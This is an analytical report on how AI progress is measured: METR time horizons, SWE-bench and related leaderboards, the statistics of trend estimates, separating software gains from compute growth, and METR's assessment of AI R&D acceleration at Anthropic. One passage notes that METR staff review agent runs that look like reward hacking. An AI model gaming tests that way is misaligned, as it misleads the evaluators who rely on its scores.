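| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely grew in seven months, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. The 80% figures are also sensitive to small changes in success rates, because they are much shorter than the tasks in the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, while the 50% horizon would hardly change.

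The gap is still large at a 50% success rate. If models like GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, that is about 18 times the 2.2-hour horizon at OpenAI.

Some of this gap may come from how the two organisations measure human time. METR's ratings are based on how long a newcomer to the project would need, and in METR's test newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as a maintainer. If OpenAI's bands describe researchers who know the code, correcting for this would reduce the gap to a factor of between one and about four. The right correction is probably smaller, because METR measured the difference on short issues, and learning the code takes up a smaller share of a week-long task.

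The tasks also differ, because METR removes those that turn out to be broken, while real requests can be vague or impossible. If nobody could complete 15% of real requests, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With a slope of 0.6, that would make the 80% horizon about five times shorter, while the 50% horizon would shrink by a factor of only 1.5. Naam replies to critics who raised impossible tasks, but their objection shows why an 80% standard is so sensitive to failures that have little to do with ability.

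The measures of success also differ. METR's scoring program checks the final result, while OpenAI counts whether the agent finished without intervention. A researcher might intervene to change the goal or save time, even when the agent would have succeeded anyway. Anthropic measures a share of all work rather than a success rate, and estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August.

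Naam also compares models indirectly, estimating their horizons from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of using METR's measurements. This matters most for Naam's largest ratios, 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google, which come from an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September. METR's usual relationship between 80% and 50% horizons would put that model's 50% horizon above 100 hours, far beyond the work week reported from METR's November update.

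Naam is right that a company using a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's chart cannot give it a week's work and expect it back finished. METR's studies of mergeable code support this. But the factor of 33 also reflects a stricter success rate, different human completion times and less tidy tasks, so it is not the size of an error in METR's measurements. The companies' data so far give little reason to think that progress on real work has stalled.

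OpenAI's interviews add some evidence about how well agents choose what to try. According to The Rundown AI, researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas that OpenAI examined, but said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. No benchmark in the table would have measured Codex's contribution well.

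### Which benchmark for which purpose?

Multi-step SWE is the closest match so far to work that arrives as a series of requests from a colleague, and it still distinguishes between the best models. SWE Atlas is more useful for finding out why an agent's code needs so much review, because it tests the skills surrounding coding one at a time. SlopCodeBench suits questions about maintainability. RE-Bench is still the closest of these benchmarks to AI research, though its problems are small compared with research at a leading lab. None of these benchmarks replaces a review by the people who will maintain the code.

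The same benchmarks are poor choices for measuring a trend over several years. SWE-bench Verified has task-by-task results for 134 systems, while Multi-step SWE has results for nine recent models and the SlopCodeBench paper has results for 15. Analysts could run older models on the new tests, but most would probably solve almost nothing, because even among the nine recent models on Multi-step SWE, the weakest, Grok 4.7, solves only 1.4% of the chains. It passes 13.9% of the individual steps, though, so the share of steps passed could give a usable trend sooner than the solve rate.

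## How many results does each benchmark offer for a trend?

Developers and researchers have published hundreds of SWE-bench scores, but only a few are useful for estimating a trend. A useful result needs a date, a known model and the same test conditions as the results before and after it. Measuring software progress also requires a training compute figure for the model. To measure how fast the frontier is moving, analysts narrow the list further to models that beat every earlier one.

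### Submissions to SWE-bench

Anyone can submit results to SWE-bench, and the number of submissions grew quickly in 2025. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (Martinez and Franch, 2025) reports 68 submissions to Lite, a 300-task subset that is cheaper to run, and 79 to Verified as of June. By 18 September, Lite had 79 and Verified had 133, according to *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026). Every system on the leaderboard for the full 2,294 tasks is also on Lite or Verified.

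SWE-bench Lite has 79 entries but offers far fewer points for a trend in models. Fifteen entries combine several models, and nine don't name their model. The other 55 use only 12 models between them, and 39 of those 55 use GPT-4, GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 17 entries for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are very useful for studying how harnesses affect one model, but they provide only one point for a trend across models. Lite has also stopped growing. As of September, its newest entry was from June.

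On Verified, 94 of the 133 entries use a single model. An entry's date is when a team submitted it, which may be long after the model's release. Some entries are dated before Verified existed because the organisers carried over the dates from Lite.

### Models in the same harness

Even the SWE-bench team's own series, in which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent, spans two versions of the harness. Version 1 reads commands from the model's text and version 2 uses the model's built-in tool calling, so the team warns that results from the two are not necessarily comparable. The leaderboard is also "infrequently updated", as Willison (2026) notes in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*.

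The evaluation company Vals AI offers a larger set. Its SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had 88 results on 1 September 2026, 84 of them from different models run in mini-SWE-agent. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard because scores had saturated. The leaderboard doesn't list release dates, but if we order the 84 models by release, about 13 beat every earlier one. Some did so by very little. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 by three tasks out of 500, and GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by the same margin. About ten of the 13 scored below 83.6%, which is roughly the highest score a model can fairly get given SWE-bench's flawed tasks.

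Epoch AI runs its own version of SWE-bench Verified with 484 of the tasks. When it upgraded its harness in February 2026, scores rose significantly. Epoch AI then re-evaluated only key models, and its default graph leaves out all results from before the upgrade.

SWE-bench Pro (Deng and colleagues) has a shorter list. In October 2026, its public leaderboard had 25 models, 20 run in the SWE-agent harness and five in mini-SWE-agent. Even those 20 ran under different limits, some with 50 steps and a cost cap and others with 250 steps and no cap. About seven of them set a record when ordered by release date. The last three records are Claude models' scores of 42.7%, 43.6% and 45.9%, each with a margin of error of 3.6 points.

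Adding results from other leaderboards can change the order of the models. On Scale AI's leaderboard, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 59.1% to 51.9%. CAIS has tested models back to GPT-4o in a different harness, and in its results Opus 4.6 leads by 56.7% to 50.5%.

### METR's shorter record

METR has far fewer results for HCAST and RE-Bench, but it produces them all itself, with the same tasks and human times. Its first task set covered 33 models released between 2019 and November 2025, 17 of them frontier models. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* takes its figures from METR, so it adds no independent results. Epoch AI also notes that most of the models ran in one harness. METR now uses a small separate set of tasks to choose each model's harness, so harnesses can differ between models.

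For the revised task set of January 2026, METR re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of them frontier models. It gives three reasons for leaving out the rest:

- Some models were no longer publicly available.
- Others, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed significant changes to the part of the harness that handles tools.
- Some had been far from the frontier at release, so they were unlikely to change the trend.

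METR used its old evaluation software to make two of its estimates on the new tasks, for an early GPT-4 version and o1-preview. OpenAI has since withdrawn both models.

Evaluating one model usually takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR first sets up access to the model and chooses a harness, then runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs. These should take about a day, but software failures and faulty tasks often force restarts, and several people have to review runs that look like reward hacking. METR added eight models between February and May 2026, but by then it still had no results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

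The counts in each row of the table narrow from left to right. The last column counts the record-setting models whose developers published enough information to calculate training compute. A dash means the number isn't in the published data.

| Source of results | Date of count | All results | Different models | Same harness | New records | Records with published compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
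| SWE-bench, full set | 18 Sept 2025 | None beyond Lite and Verified | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Lite | 18 Sept 2025 | 79 | 12, not counting combinations | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, official | 18 Sept 2025 | 133 | – | – | – | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI | 1 Sept 2026 | 88 | 85 | 84 | About 13 | 0 |
| SWE-bench Pro, Scale AI | Oct 2026 | 25 | 25 | 20 | About 7 | 3 |
| HCAST and RE-Bench, first task set | Nov 2025 | 33 | 33 | Most | 17 | 1 |
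| HCAST and RE-Bench, revised | Jan 2026 | 14 | 14 | Most | 11 | 0 |

The figures in the last column are low because most record-setting models are proprietary. A reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. Outsiders can estimate the missing compute figures, but this adds a good deal of uncertainty.

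Only three of the 25 models on the SWE-bench Pro leaderboard have published training compute figures, so only these can be used to compare capability with compute. They are Llama 3.1 405B, which scored 11.2%, Gemma 3 27B (11.4%) and Qwen3-235B (21.4%). All three were released within a nine-month span, and none is from the past year.

### How precise is a slope?

The number of results matters because it limits how precisely we can estimate the rate of progress. Suppose METR measures the time horizons of n models released at even intervals over T years, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The slope of the line is the number of doublings a year. Its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in the slope, is

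standard error = s ÷ (T × √(n(n + 1) ÷ (12(n − 1))))

Here s is the scatter, or how far a typical model lies from the line. Suppose s is half a doubling, so a typical horizon is off the line by a factor of about 1.4, and T is two years. With six results, the expression under the square root is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.7, so the standard error is 0.5 ÷ (2 × √0.7), or about 0.30 doublings a year. With 33 results it is about 0.15.

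If the measured rate is three doublings a year, the doubling time is four months. Two standard errors in either direction give a range of 3.3 to 5.0 months with six results and 3.6 to 4.4 months with 33. In practice we would also have to estimate the scatter from the same six points, which widens the six-result range to about 3.1 to 5.5 months.

Lengthening the period that results cover improves a trend estimate more than adding results within the same period. Spreading six results over four years instead of two halves the standard error, which would otherwise take 33 results over the two years. Early saturation therefore limits how precisely a benchmark can measure a trend. SWE-bench Verified was most informative from 2024 to about mid-2025, and a dozen evenly spaced results over 18 months would give a standard error of 0.31, slightly worse than six results over two years.

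The formula is optimistic because it assumes that the models' errors are independent and that nobody selected the results for being good. Assuming the same scatter, it gives a standard error of 0.18 doublings a year for METR's 11 frontier models, which were released over about 2.7 years. METR's own interval for the doubling time in that period (107 to 161 days) corresponds to a larger standard error, about 0.29, partly because it also accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

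### Related models and shared tasks

Many of the models on a leaderboard are closely related. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba developed 42 of the 84 models that Vals AI ran in mini-SWE-agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 each appear in three sizes. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, so if the data suit SWE-bench well, all of those models will score above the trend line.

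Suppose the 33 results in the example came from 11 releases of three related models each. If all the errors were independent, the standard error would be about 0.14. If the errors within each release had a correlation of 0.5, it would be 0.19. If they were identical, it would be 0.24, the same as with only one model per release.

Shared tasks are a bigger problem for METR. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. Since every model attempts the same tasks, testing more models doesn't average this error out. The error has little effect on the slope if it affects all the models equally, but a few tasks can change one model's horizon a lot. The revised set includes only five RE-Bench problems, all public. When METR left out every public task, the horizon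 of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the high RE-Bench scores are probably genuine, since Opus 4.6 does well on similar optimisation problems elsewhere.

Errors in the analysis can also affect all the newest models at once. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its success curves. Adding more models would not have revealed the mistake. The correction shortened the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. If the error had grown steadily from zero to 20% over two years, it would have added 0.16 doublings a year to the slope, which is as large as the standard error for 33 results.

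### Selecting the best results

Keeping only record-setting models introduces another error. Luck as well as capability helps a model set a record, and the best of many results tends to be luckier than the best of a few.

Suppose two teams submit results in one year and 30 submit two years later, with all teams in the same year equally good. If the scatter is half a doubling, the best of the two results will be about 0.28 doublings too high on average, and the best of the 30 about 1.02 too high. The line between the two records will then be too steep by 0.37 doublings a year. This error is larger than the standard error for six results, and the formula doesn't include it. The growth in submissions to Verified during 2025 could have had this effect.

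Submissions are voluntary too, so a team whose agent does badly can choose not to submit the result. Martinez and Franch point out that submitters don't have to disclose how they obtained their results, although they think this has encouraged companies to take part. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a score comes from a first attempt or from the best of ten versions.

METR's record has less of this problem. Its policy is to publish a horizon for any public model once it has an estimate it is confident in, whether the result is high or low. But METR still decides which models to test, and tends to favour those that matter for assessing risks from autonomous AI.

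### Running old models again

The most direct way to lengthen a newer benchmark's record is to test older models on it. A model trained before the benchmark came out can't have learned its published answers. Developers often withdraw proprietary models, but anyone with a copy of an open model can still run it. Open models are also more likely to have known training compute.

The cost of running SWE-bench is manageable. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) puts an average run on Verified at $350 to $500. At Vals AI's listed prices per task, running all 500 tasks would cost about $135 with GPT-5 and $645 with Claude Opus 5.

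These results can extend the trend only if the old model works properly in the new harness, which is doubtful for a model that wasn't trained for modern tool calling. The model also has to solve enough tasks for its score to be a useful measure of its ability. Codestral, a coding model from May 2024, solved about 1.5% of SWE-bench Pro, with a margin of error of 1.5 points, which shows little more than that it was weak. If the new points come only from open models, they give a trend for open models, and applying it to the proprietary frontier means assuming that both improve at the same pace.

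Repeating a test also shows how stable a score is. An earlier list from Deng and colleagues, with only seven models, gave GPT-5 36.3% with SWE-agent at a high reasoning setting. They described those results as initial runs that might change. The October 2026 list gives GPT-5 41.8% with the same harness and setting.

### Joining benchmarks on one scale

Analysts can also connect a short record to other benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with 41 benchmarks, linking them through models that have taken more than one. It builds on a method from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. In simplified form, the expected score is

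expected score = σ(C − D)

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's success curve. The full version also lets some benchmarks separate models more sharply than others.

Suppose model X scores 80% and model Y 50% on an older benchmark. On a newer, harder one, Y scores 20% and model Z 50%. X and Z are each 1.39 units above Y, because the natural logarithm of 80 ÷ 20 is 1.39. The method therefore rates X and Z as equally capable, even though nobody has tested them on the same benchmark.

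This comparison depends entirely on Y. If a better harness had raised Y's score on the newer benchmark from 20% to 35%, Z would appear only 0.62 units above Y and well below X. If the two benchmarks had many models in common, each such error would matter less, unless the errors all went in the same direction. Epoch AI lists better infrastructure for comparing scores like for like among the improvements still to make.

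The scale assumes that one number can describe a model's ability on every benchmark, though it doesn't assume any particular rate of progress over time, as Ho and colleagues point out. Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it measures broad capability rather than specific skills. If models are improving faster at agentic coding than at other things, the ECI will understate that progress. The LessWrong post *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are easy for people and hard for AI models. Using separate abilities should describe the models better, but it leaves fewer results for estimating each one.

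### Using results for each task

An overall score hides which tasks a model solved. Task-level data can show that two models with the same score solved very different tasks, and can link leaderboards that have few agents in common. Ge and colleagues use such data from four coding benchmarks to estimate separate abilities for models and harnesses:

chance of success = σ(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)

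They can then predict results for an untested pairing of model and harness, as long as each appears elsewhere in the data. On SWE-bench Verified, their predictions ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 93% of the time, compared with 85% when using only each task's average success rate. Predictions for a completely new benchmark were much weaker. On SWE-bench Pro, the best version reached 70%, compared with 91% for a model fitted with that benchmark's results included.

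The method could also make retesting old models cheaper. Ge and colleagues choose tasks that the agent has a roughly even chance of solving, because a result on a very easy or very hard task adds little information about its ability. Before the agent attempts any tasks, their estimate of its ability is about as accurate as one based on ten random tasks. This advantage disappears by about 40 tasks, because the agent's own results then carry more weight than the initial prediction.

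All of this assumes, on thin evidence, that a good harness helps every model by the same amount. Adding the two abilities gave the most accurate predictions (93.9%), but using only the larger was nearly as accurate (93.7%). Ge and colleagues caution that the assumption may fail as developers train models together with specialised harnesses. Their method also excludes agents that use several models or don't disclose which one they use, which would rule out many submissions to Verified.

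Stanford AIMS Lab's page on SWE-bench Verified has 67,000 task results, from 134 systems that each attempted 500 tasks. Having many results per system makes the estimate of each system's ability more precise, but a trend can still use only 134 systems, and far fewer distinct models. Testing those models on more tasks won't reduce any scatter around the trend line that comes from one developer having better data than another.

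## How is software progress separated from growth in training compute?

Analysts separate software progress from compute growth in two main ways. They either hold the score fixed and measure how fast the training compute needed to reach it falls, or fit a statistical model in which capability depends on both compute and date. Anson Ho, who collected the published estimates for Epoch AI, calls these approaches "lines on a graph" and "fancy statistics".

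### The least compute for a given score

Suppose the cheapest model to reach a certain score took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and 18 months later another model reaches the same score with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fivefold saving in a year and a half. To turn it into a yearly rate, we raise it to the power of 12 ÷ 18:

yearly gain = 5^(12/18) ≈ 2.9

The compute needed for that score falls by a factor of 2.9 a year, so it halves about every eight months. With more than two models, the analyst plots the compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and measures the slope.

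This method assumes little about how capability depends on compute, but it needs models with nearly the same score. Analysts therefore group models within a narrow band of capability. Each group usually has only a few models, so one wrong compute figure can change the estimate a lot. If the later model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the gain is 1.8 times a year instead of 2.9.

Short gaps between models make such errors much worse. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and according to Epoch AI, GPT-5 performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. The same formula gives an annual efficiency gain of 5¹², or roughly 244 million times. That figure is implausible, because OpenAI's improvements probably took much longer than a month and xAI may have been using less efficient methods all along. Even a factor-of-two error in one of the compute figures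 would change the result by a factor of 2¹², or about 4,100.

Another line on a graph gave a 30,000-fold gain per year. Ho dismisses such results as outliers and uses the median across many lines, but still finds that the outliers undermine confidence in the method.

Distillation is a further problem, because this method uses the model with the least training compute at each level, and that model may have learned from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If analysts count only the small model's compute, they record a gain of more than thirtyfold.

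### Compute and date in one equation

The statistical approach uses models at all levels of capability. In its simplest form, the equation is

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + g × date

with the date in years. The coefficient b is the amount of capability that ten times as much compute adds at a given date. The coefficient g is the amount that a year of better software adds at a given level of compute.

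To get the yearly efficiency gain, we ask how many times more compute the old methods would need to match one year of software progress. If that factor is k, then b × log₁₀(k) = g, so

yearly gain = k = 10^(g ÷ b)

For example, if tenfold compute adds 0.4 units and a year of software adds 0.3, the gain is 10^0.75, or 5.6 times a year.

Training compute grows over time as software improves, so their effects are hard to separate. On the scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues in 2025, the frontier rises about 0.55 units a year, while training compute grows about fivefold a year, which adds 0.7 to its base-10 logarithm. If g is the yearly gain from software and b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, any pair of values for which g + 0.7b = 0.55 fits that trend equally well.

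| Software adds per year (g) | Tenfold compute adds (b) | Implied yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 0.501 units | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 units | 0.358 units | 6.9 times |
| 0.4 units | 0.215 units | 73 times |

Small changes in how credit is divided between software and compute produce large changes in the estimated yearly gain, because the ratio of the coefficients is an exponent. To determine which row is right, analysts need models that depart from the trend of newer models using more compute, such as small recent models and large old ones. Families of models trained with the same recipe at different sizes, such as Llama 3.1, give a more direct estimate of b.

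A comparison of two OpenAI models applies the same idea on a small scale. The open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, which is several years older, but scores much higher on MMLU. The scores of other GPT models can be used to estimate roughly how much extra compute would have produced the same improvement. Epoch AI puts the gain at the equivalent of multiplying training compute by 2 to 5 each year between the two releases.

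### The published rates

Ho and colleagues produced the oldest of the main estimates in 2024. They consider only pre-training and measure capability by how well a model predicts standard passages of text. Instead of using total compute, they estimate how much improved methods increase a model's effective parameters and effective training data. Since compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of these two growth rates. For instance, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, effective compute would double every eight. They found a doubling time close to eight months, which is about a threefold gain per year.

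Three estimates from 2025 use broader measures. Ho, Denain and colleagues use their common capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scher looks at how little training compute models need to pass successive thresholds on a capability score. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker use METR's time horizon. The table gives the rates as Epoch AI lists them.

| Estimate | Measure of capability | Yearly gain | Range |
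|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 (95%) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, main method | Common scale from many benchmarks | 6 times | 2 to 50 (95%, across model families) |
| Same, ordinary regression | Same scale | 20 times | 7 to 40 (95%) |
| Same, direct observation | Same scale | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| Scher | Thresholds on a capability score | 16 times (median) | 2 to 200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) |
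| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | METR's time horizon | 3 times | 2 to 40 (95%) |

The three results from Ho, Denain and colleagues vary widely with the method. They use the same capability scale, but their central estimates range from 6 to 20 times a year. Over three years, those rates compound to savings of 216-fold and 8,000-fold.

The range for the 2024 estimate is wider than the one originally published because a later calculation used updated data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of only 2 to 6 times a year, citing a 2024 study. That range greatly understates the uncertainty.

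Ho's own best guess for the rate of software progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50 times. The guess is meant to cover all training compute, including post-training, which the published estimates mostly leave out because there is too little data. Ho presents it as informal and expects it to shift from day to day.

Running a model at a fixed level of performance is also getting cheaper, though this is a separate rate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of a given score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, based on the prices of open-weight models and excluding the effect of better hardware. Tadepalli combines this with three training-based estimates to get a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. The combined figure is useful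 for estimating how much research a fixed stock of chips could do, which is Tadepalli's question, but it mixes the cost of running models with the cost of training them.

AI research keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, which assume no growth in compute or human staff. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%.

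### Estimates from agentic work

Of the main estimates, only Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's focuses on agentic work. The text-prediction estimate involves no agents, and a scale built from many benchmarks mixes coding with other abilities.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker attribute 46% of the growth in METR's time horizon to software and the rest to training compute. We can check roughly how this fits with their gain of three times a year. If the time horizon depends on effective compute, software's share of its logarithmic growth is

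software's share = log(software gain) ÷ [log(software gain) + log(compute growth)]

If software improves 3x a year and training compute grows 5x, software's share of the progress is 41%. At the ends of the range for the software gain, 2x and 40x, the share is 30% and 70%. The share is therefore less uncertain than the yearly gain, and it is the number that matters for many forecasts.

Tadepalli applies software's 46% share of the growth to METR's revised trend since 2023, in which the horizon doubles every 131 days. If compute had stayed constant and software had still contributed that share, the horizon would have doubled every 285 days. Tadepalli's range for the share, 31% to 71%, gives doubling times of about 14 months to 6 months.

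This reuses the 2025 estimate, so it provides no new evidence about the share. It also assumes that software would have improved just as fast without growth in compute. The forecast by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker instead assumes that slower growth in compute also slows the discovery of better software.

There seems to be no comparable estimate from SWE-bench. An analyst would have to guess the training compute of nearly every record-setting model, and any contamination that favours newer models would inflate g.

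### Laboratories with different software

The simple equation uses one date term for all laboratories, which implies that their software is equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill has objected that this is false and could bias the estimate in either direction. Ho, who made this assumption in an earlier paper, calls the objection potentially devastating. In the survey for Epoch AI, he concedes that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than the paper's estimate.

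The direction of the bias depends on which laboratories have the better software. In the earlier example, tenfold compute adds 0.4 units, software adds 0.3 a year and the true gain is 5.6 times a year. If the laboratories with ten times as much compute also have better software, worth another 0.4 units, the regression overestimates the effect of tenfold compute as 0.8 units. Since g is still 0.3, the estimated gain falls to 10^(0.3 ÷ 0.8), or 2.4 times a year.

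Now suppose the laboratories with less compute have the better software, perhaps because they had to use compute sparingly, and this advantage is worth 0.2 units. Tenfold compute then appears to add only 0.2 units, and the estimated gain rises to 32 times a year, although the true rate is the same in both cases.

One remedy is to give each developer its own constant in the equation, so that the effect of compute is estimated by comparing models from the same developer. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) uses such an equation to explain scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The constants account for a developer's lasting advantages, such as consistently better training data, but not for advantages that grow or disappear over time. Because few compute figures are published for each developer, the estimate can also rest on only a few comparisons.

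Secrecy also makes a single industry-wide rate hard to interpret. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the leaders, treats efficiency gains as available to everyone but describes this as a simplification. A company may keep its data or algorithms secret, or find an improvement that works only with its own models and harness. The best laboratory's software could be improving much faster than everyone else's, or much more slowly if the others are mostly copying what it already knows.

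### Gains that grow with scale

The estimates so far come from models that developers happened to release. Experiments can separate the causes more cleanly, because researchers can train an old and a new design on the same data with known amounts of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* for the Transformer and its predecessor, the LSTM, which processes text one token after another.

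Epoch AI reports that a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the size of the training run. An LSTM needs 6.3 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.6.

This makes it hard to separate software progress from compute growth. If researchers invented nothing after the Transformer while training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM would nearly double every year at the rate just calculated. An analyst who measures efficiency against the LSTM would report software progress of almost two times a year, although all of that growth came from larger training runs.

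On the graph of capability against training compute, such an improvement makes the line steeper instead of only moving it left. The simple equation cannot represent this because it has a single b for all dates. It will attribute some of the extra benefit of larger runs to g, as if it came from the work of later researchers.

The effect is large if it continues at the scale of real models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the change from the LSTM to the first widely scaled Transformers increased efficiency by a factor of 352. On a logarithmic scale, this accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains they found at 2023 levels of compute. Most of the rest comes from the Chinchilla rebalancing, in which developers trained smaller models on more text for the same compute. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress over a decade might increase efficiency by a factor of only about 20. That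 is less than the factor of 32 they expect from better hardware over the same period, and far below the factor of 22,000 implied by the 2024 estimate from text prediction.

According to Epoch AI, the results imply a gain of 2.2 times a year at around 10²³ FLOP. This estimate is well below Ho's guess of 10 times a year, but it leaves out post-training and takes the effect of better data from earlier studies instead of measuring it.

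Economists measure productivity as the part of economic growth that labour and capital don't explain. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out that software progress is usually measured in a similar way, as the part of progress that growth in compute doesn't explain, and that this measure is inaccurate if new algorithms mainly help large training runs. They give an extreme example in which capability rises in proportion to the level of the algorithms, but only up to a limit set by compute. With 10 units of compute, improving the algorithms from level 4 to level 10 raises capability from 40 to 100, but improving them further to level 20 adds nothing unless compute also grows.

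If real algorithms behaved like that, past software progress would be a poor guide to what researchers could achieve with a fixed amount of compute. But Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive explanation, which is that researchers may have found methods that favour large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed size, but we have little evidence about how many they would find.

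Researchers disagree about how firmly the experiments establish scale dependence. Cunningham and colleagues consider the case against the usual model conclusive. Ho is less sure, because the largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and less than 10¹⁷ for the LSTM. Applying the results to real models therefore means extrapolating by five orders of magnitude, and the effect might change over that range.

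*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* tests for scale dependence in released models by letting the coefficient on compute change over time. The coefficient was 0.64 in the first period, from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2023, and 0.13 higher in the next. All the later coefficients were higher than the first, as expected if the effect exists, but none of the increases was statistically significant. The standard error of the first coefficient alone was 0.25, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

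Scale dependence also can't explain all of the gains. Ho notes that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely reason. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it would have risen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Developers now filter their data carefully and generate training text for the skills they want, and Ho suspects that this accounts for most of the gain. An earlier attempt to divide the gains between data and parameters also attributed more to data, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse the result.

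### METR's assessment of Anthropic

AI companies know their own compute figures, and Anthropic gave METR access to some of its figures for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, staff numbers, AI use and training compute. According to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data covered pre-training and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, and scores for unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal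 systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. This figure measures a change in the speed of capability growth, not a yearly saving in compute.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *epoch ai*, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

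Other reasonable analyses of the data gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, so comparing them with other developers' models could hide some of their improvement.

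The acceleration is clearer when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made the single jump a less convincing explanation. These measurements are limited by the benchmarks, because Anthropic's models are reaching the top of the scale on more and more of them.

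METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which leaves software progress as the main candidate. Software progress must have sped up by more than overall capability did, because compute was already contributing part of the earlier growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes this argument and estimates that software would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of capability growth. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

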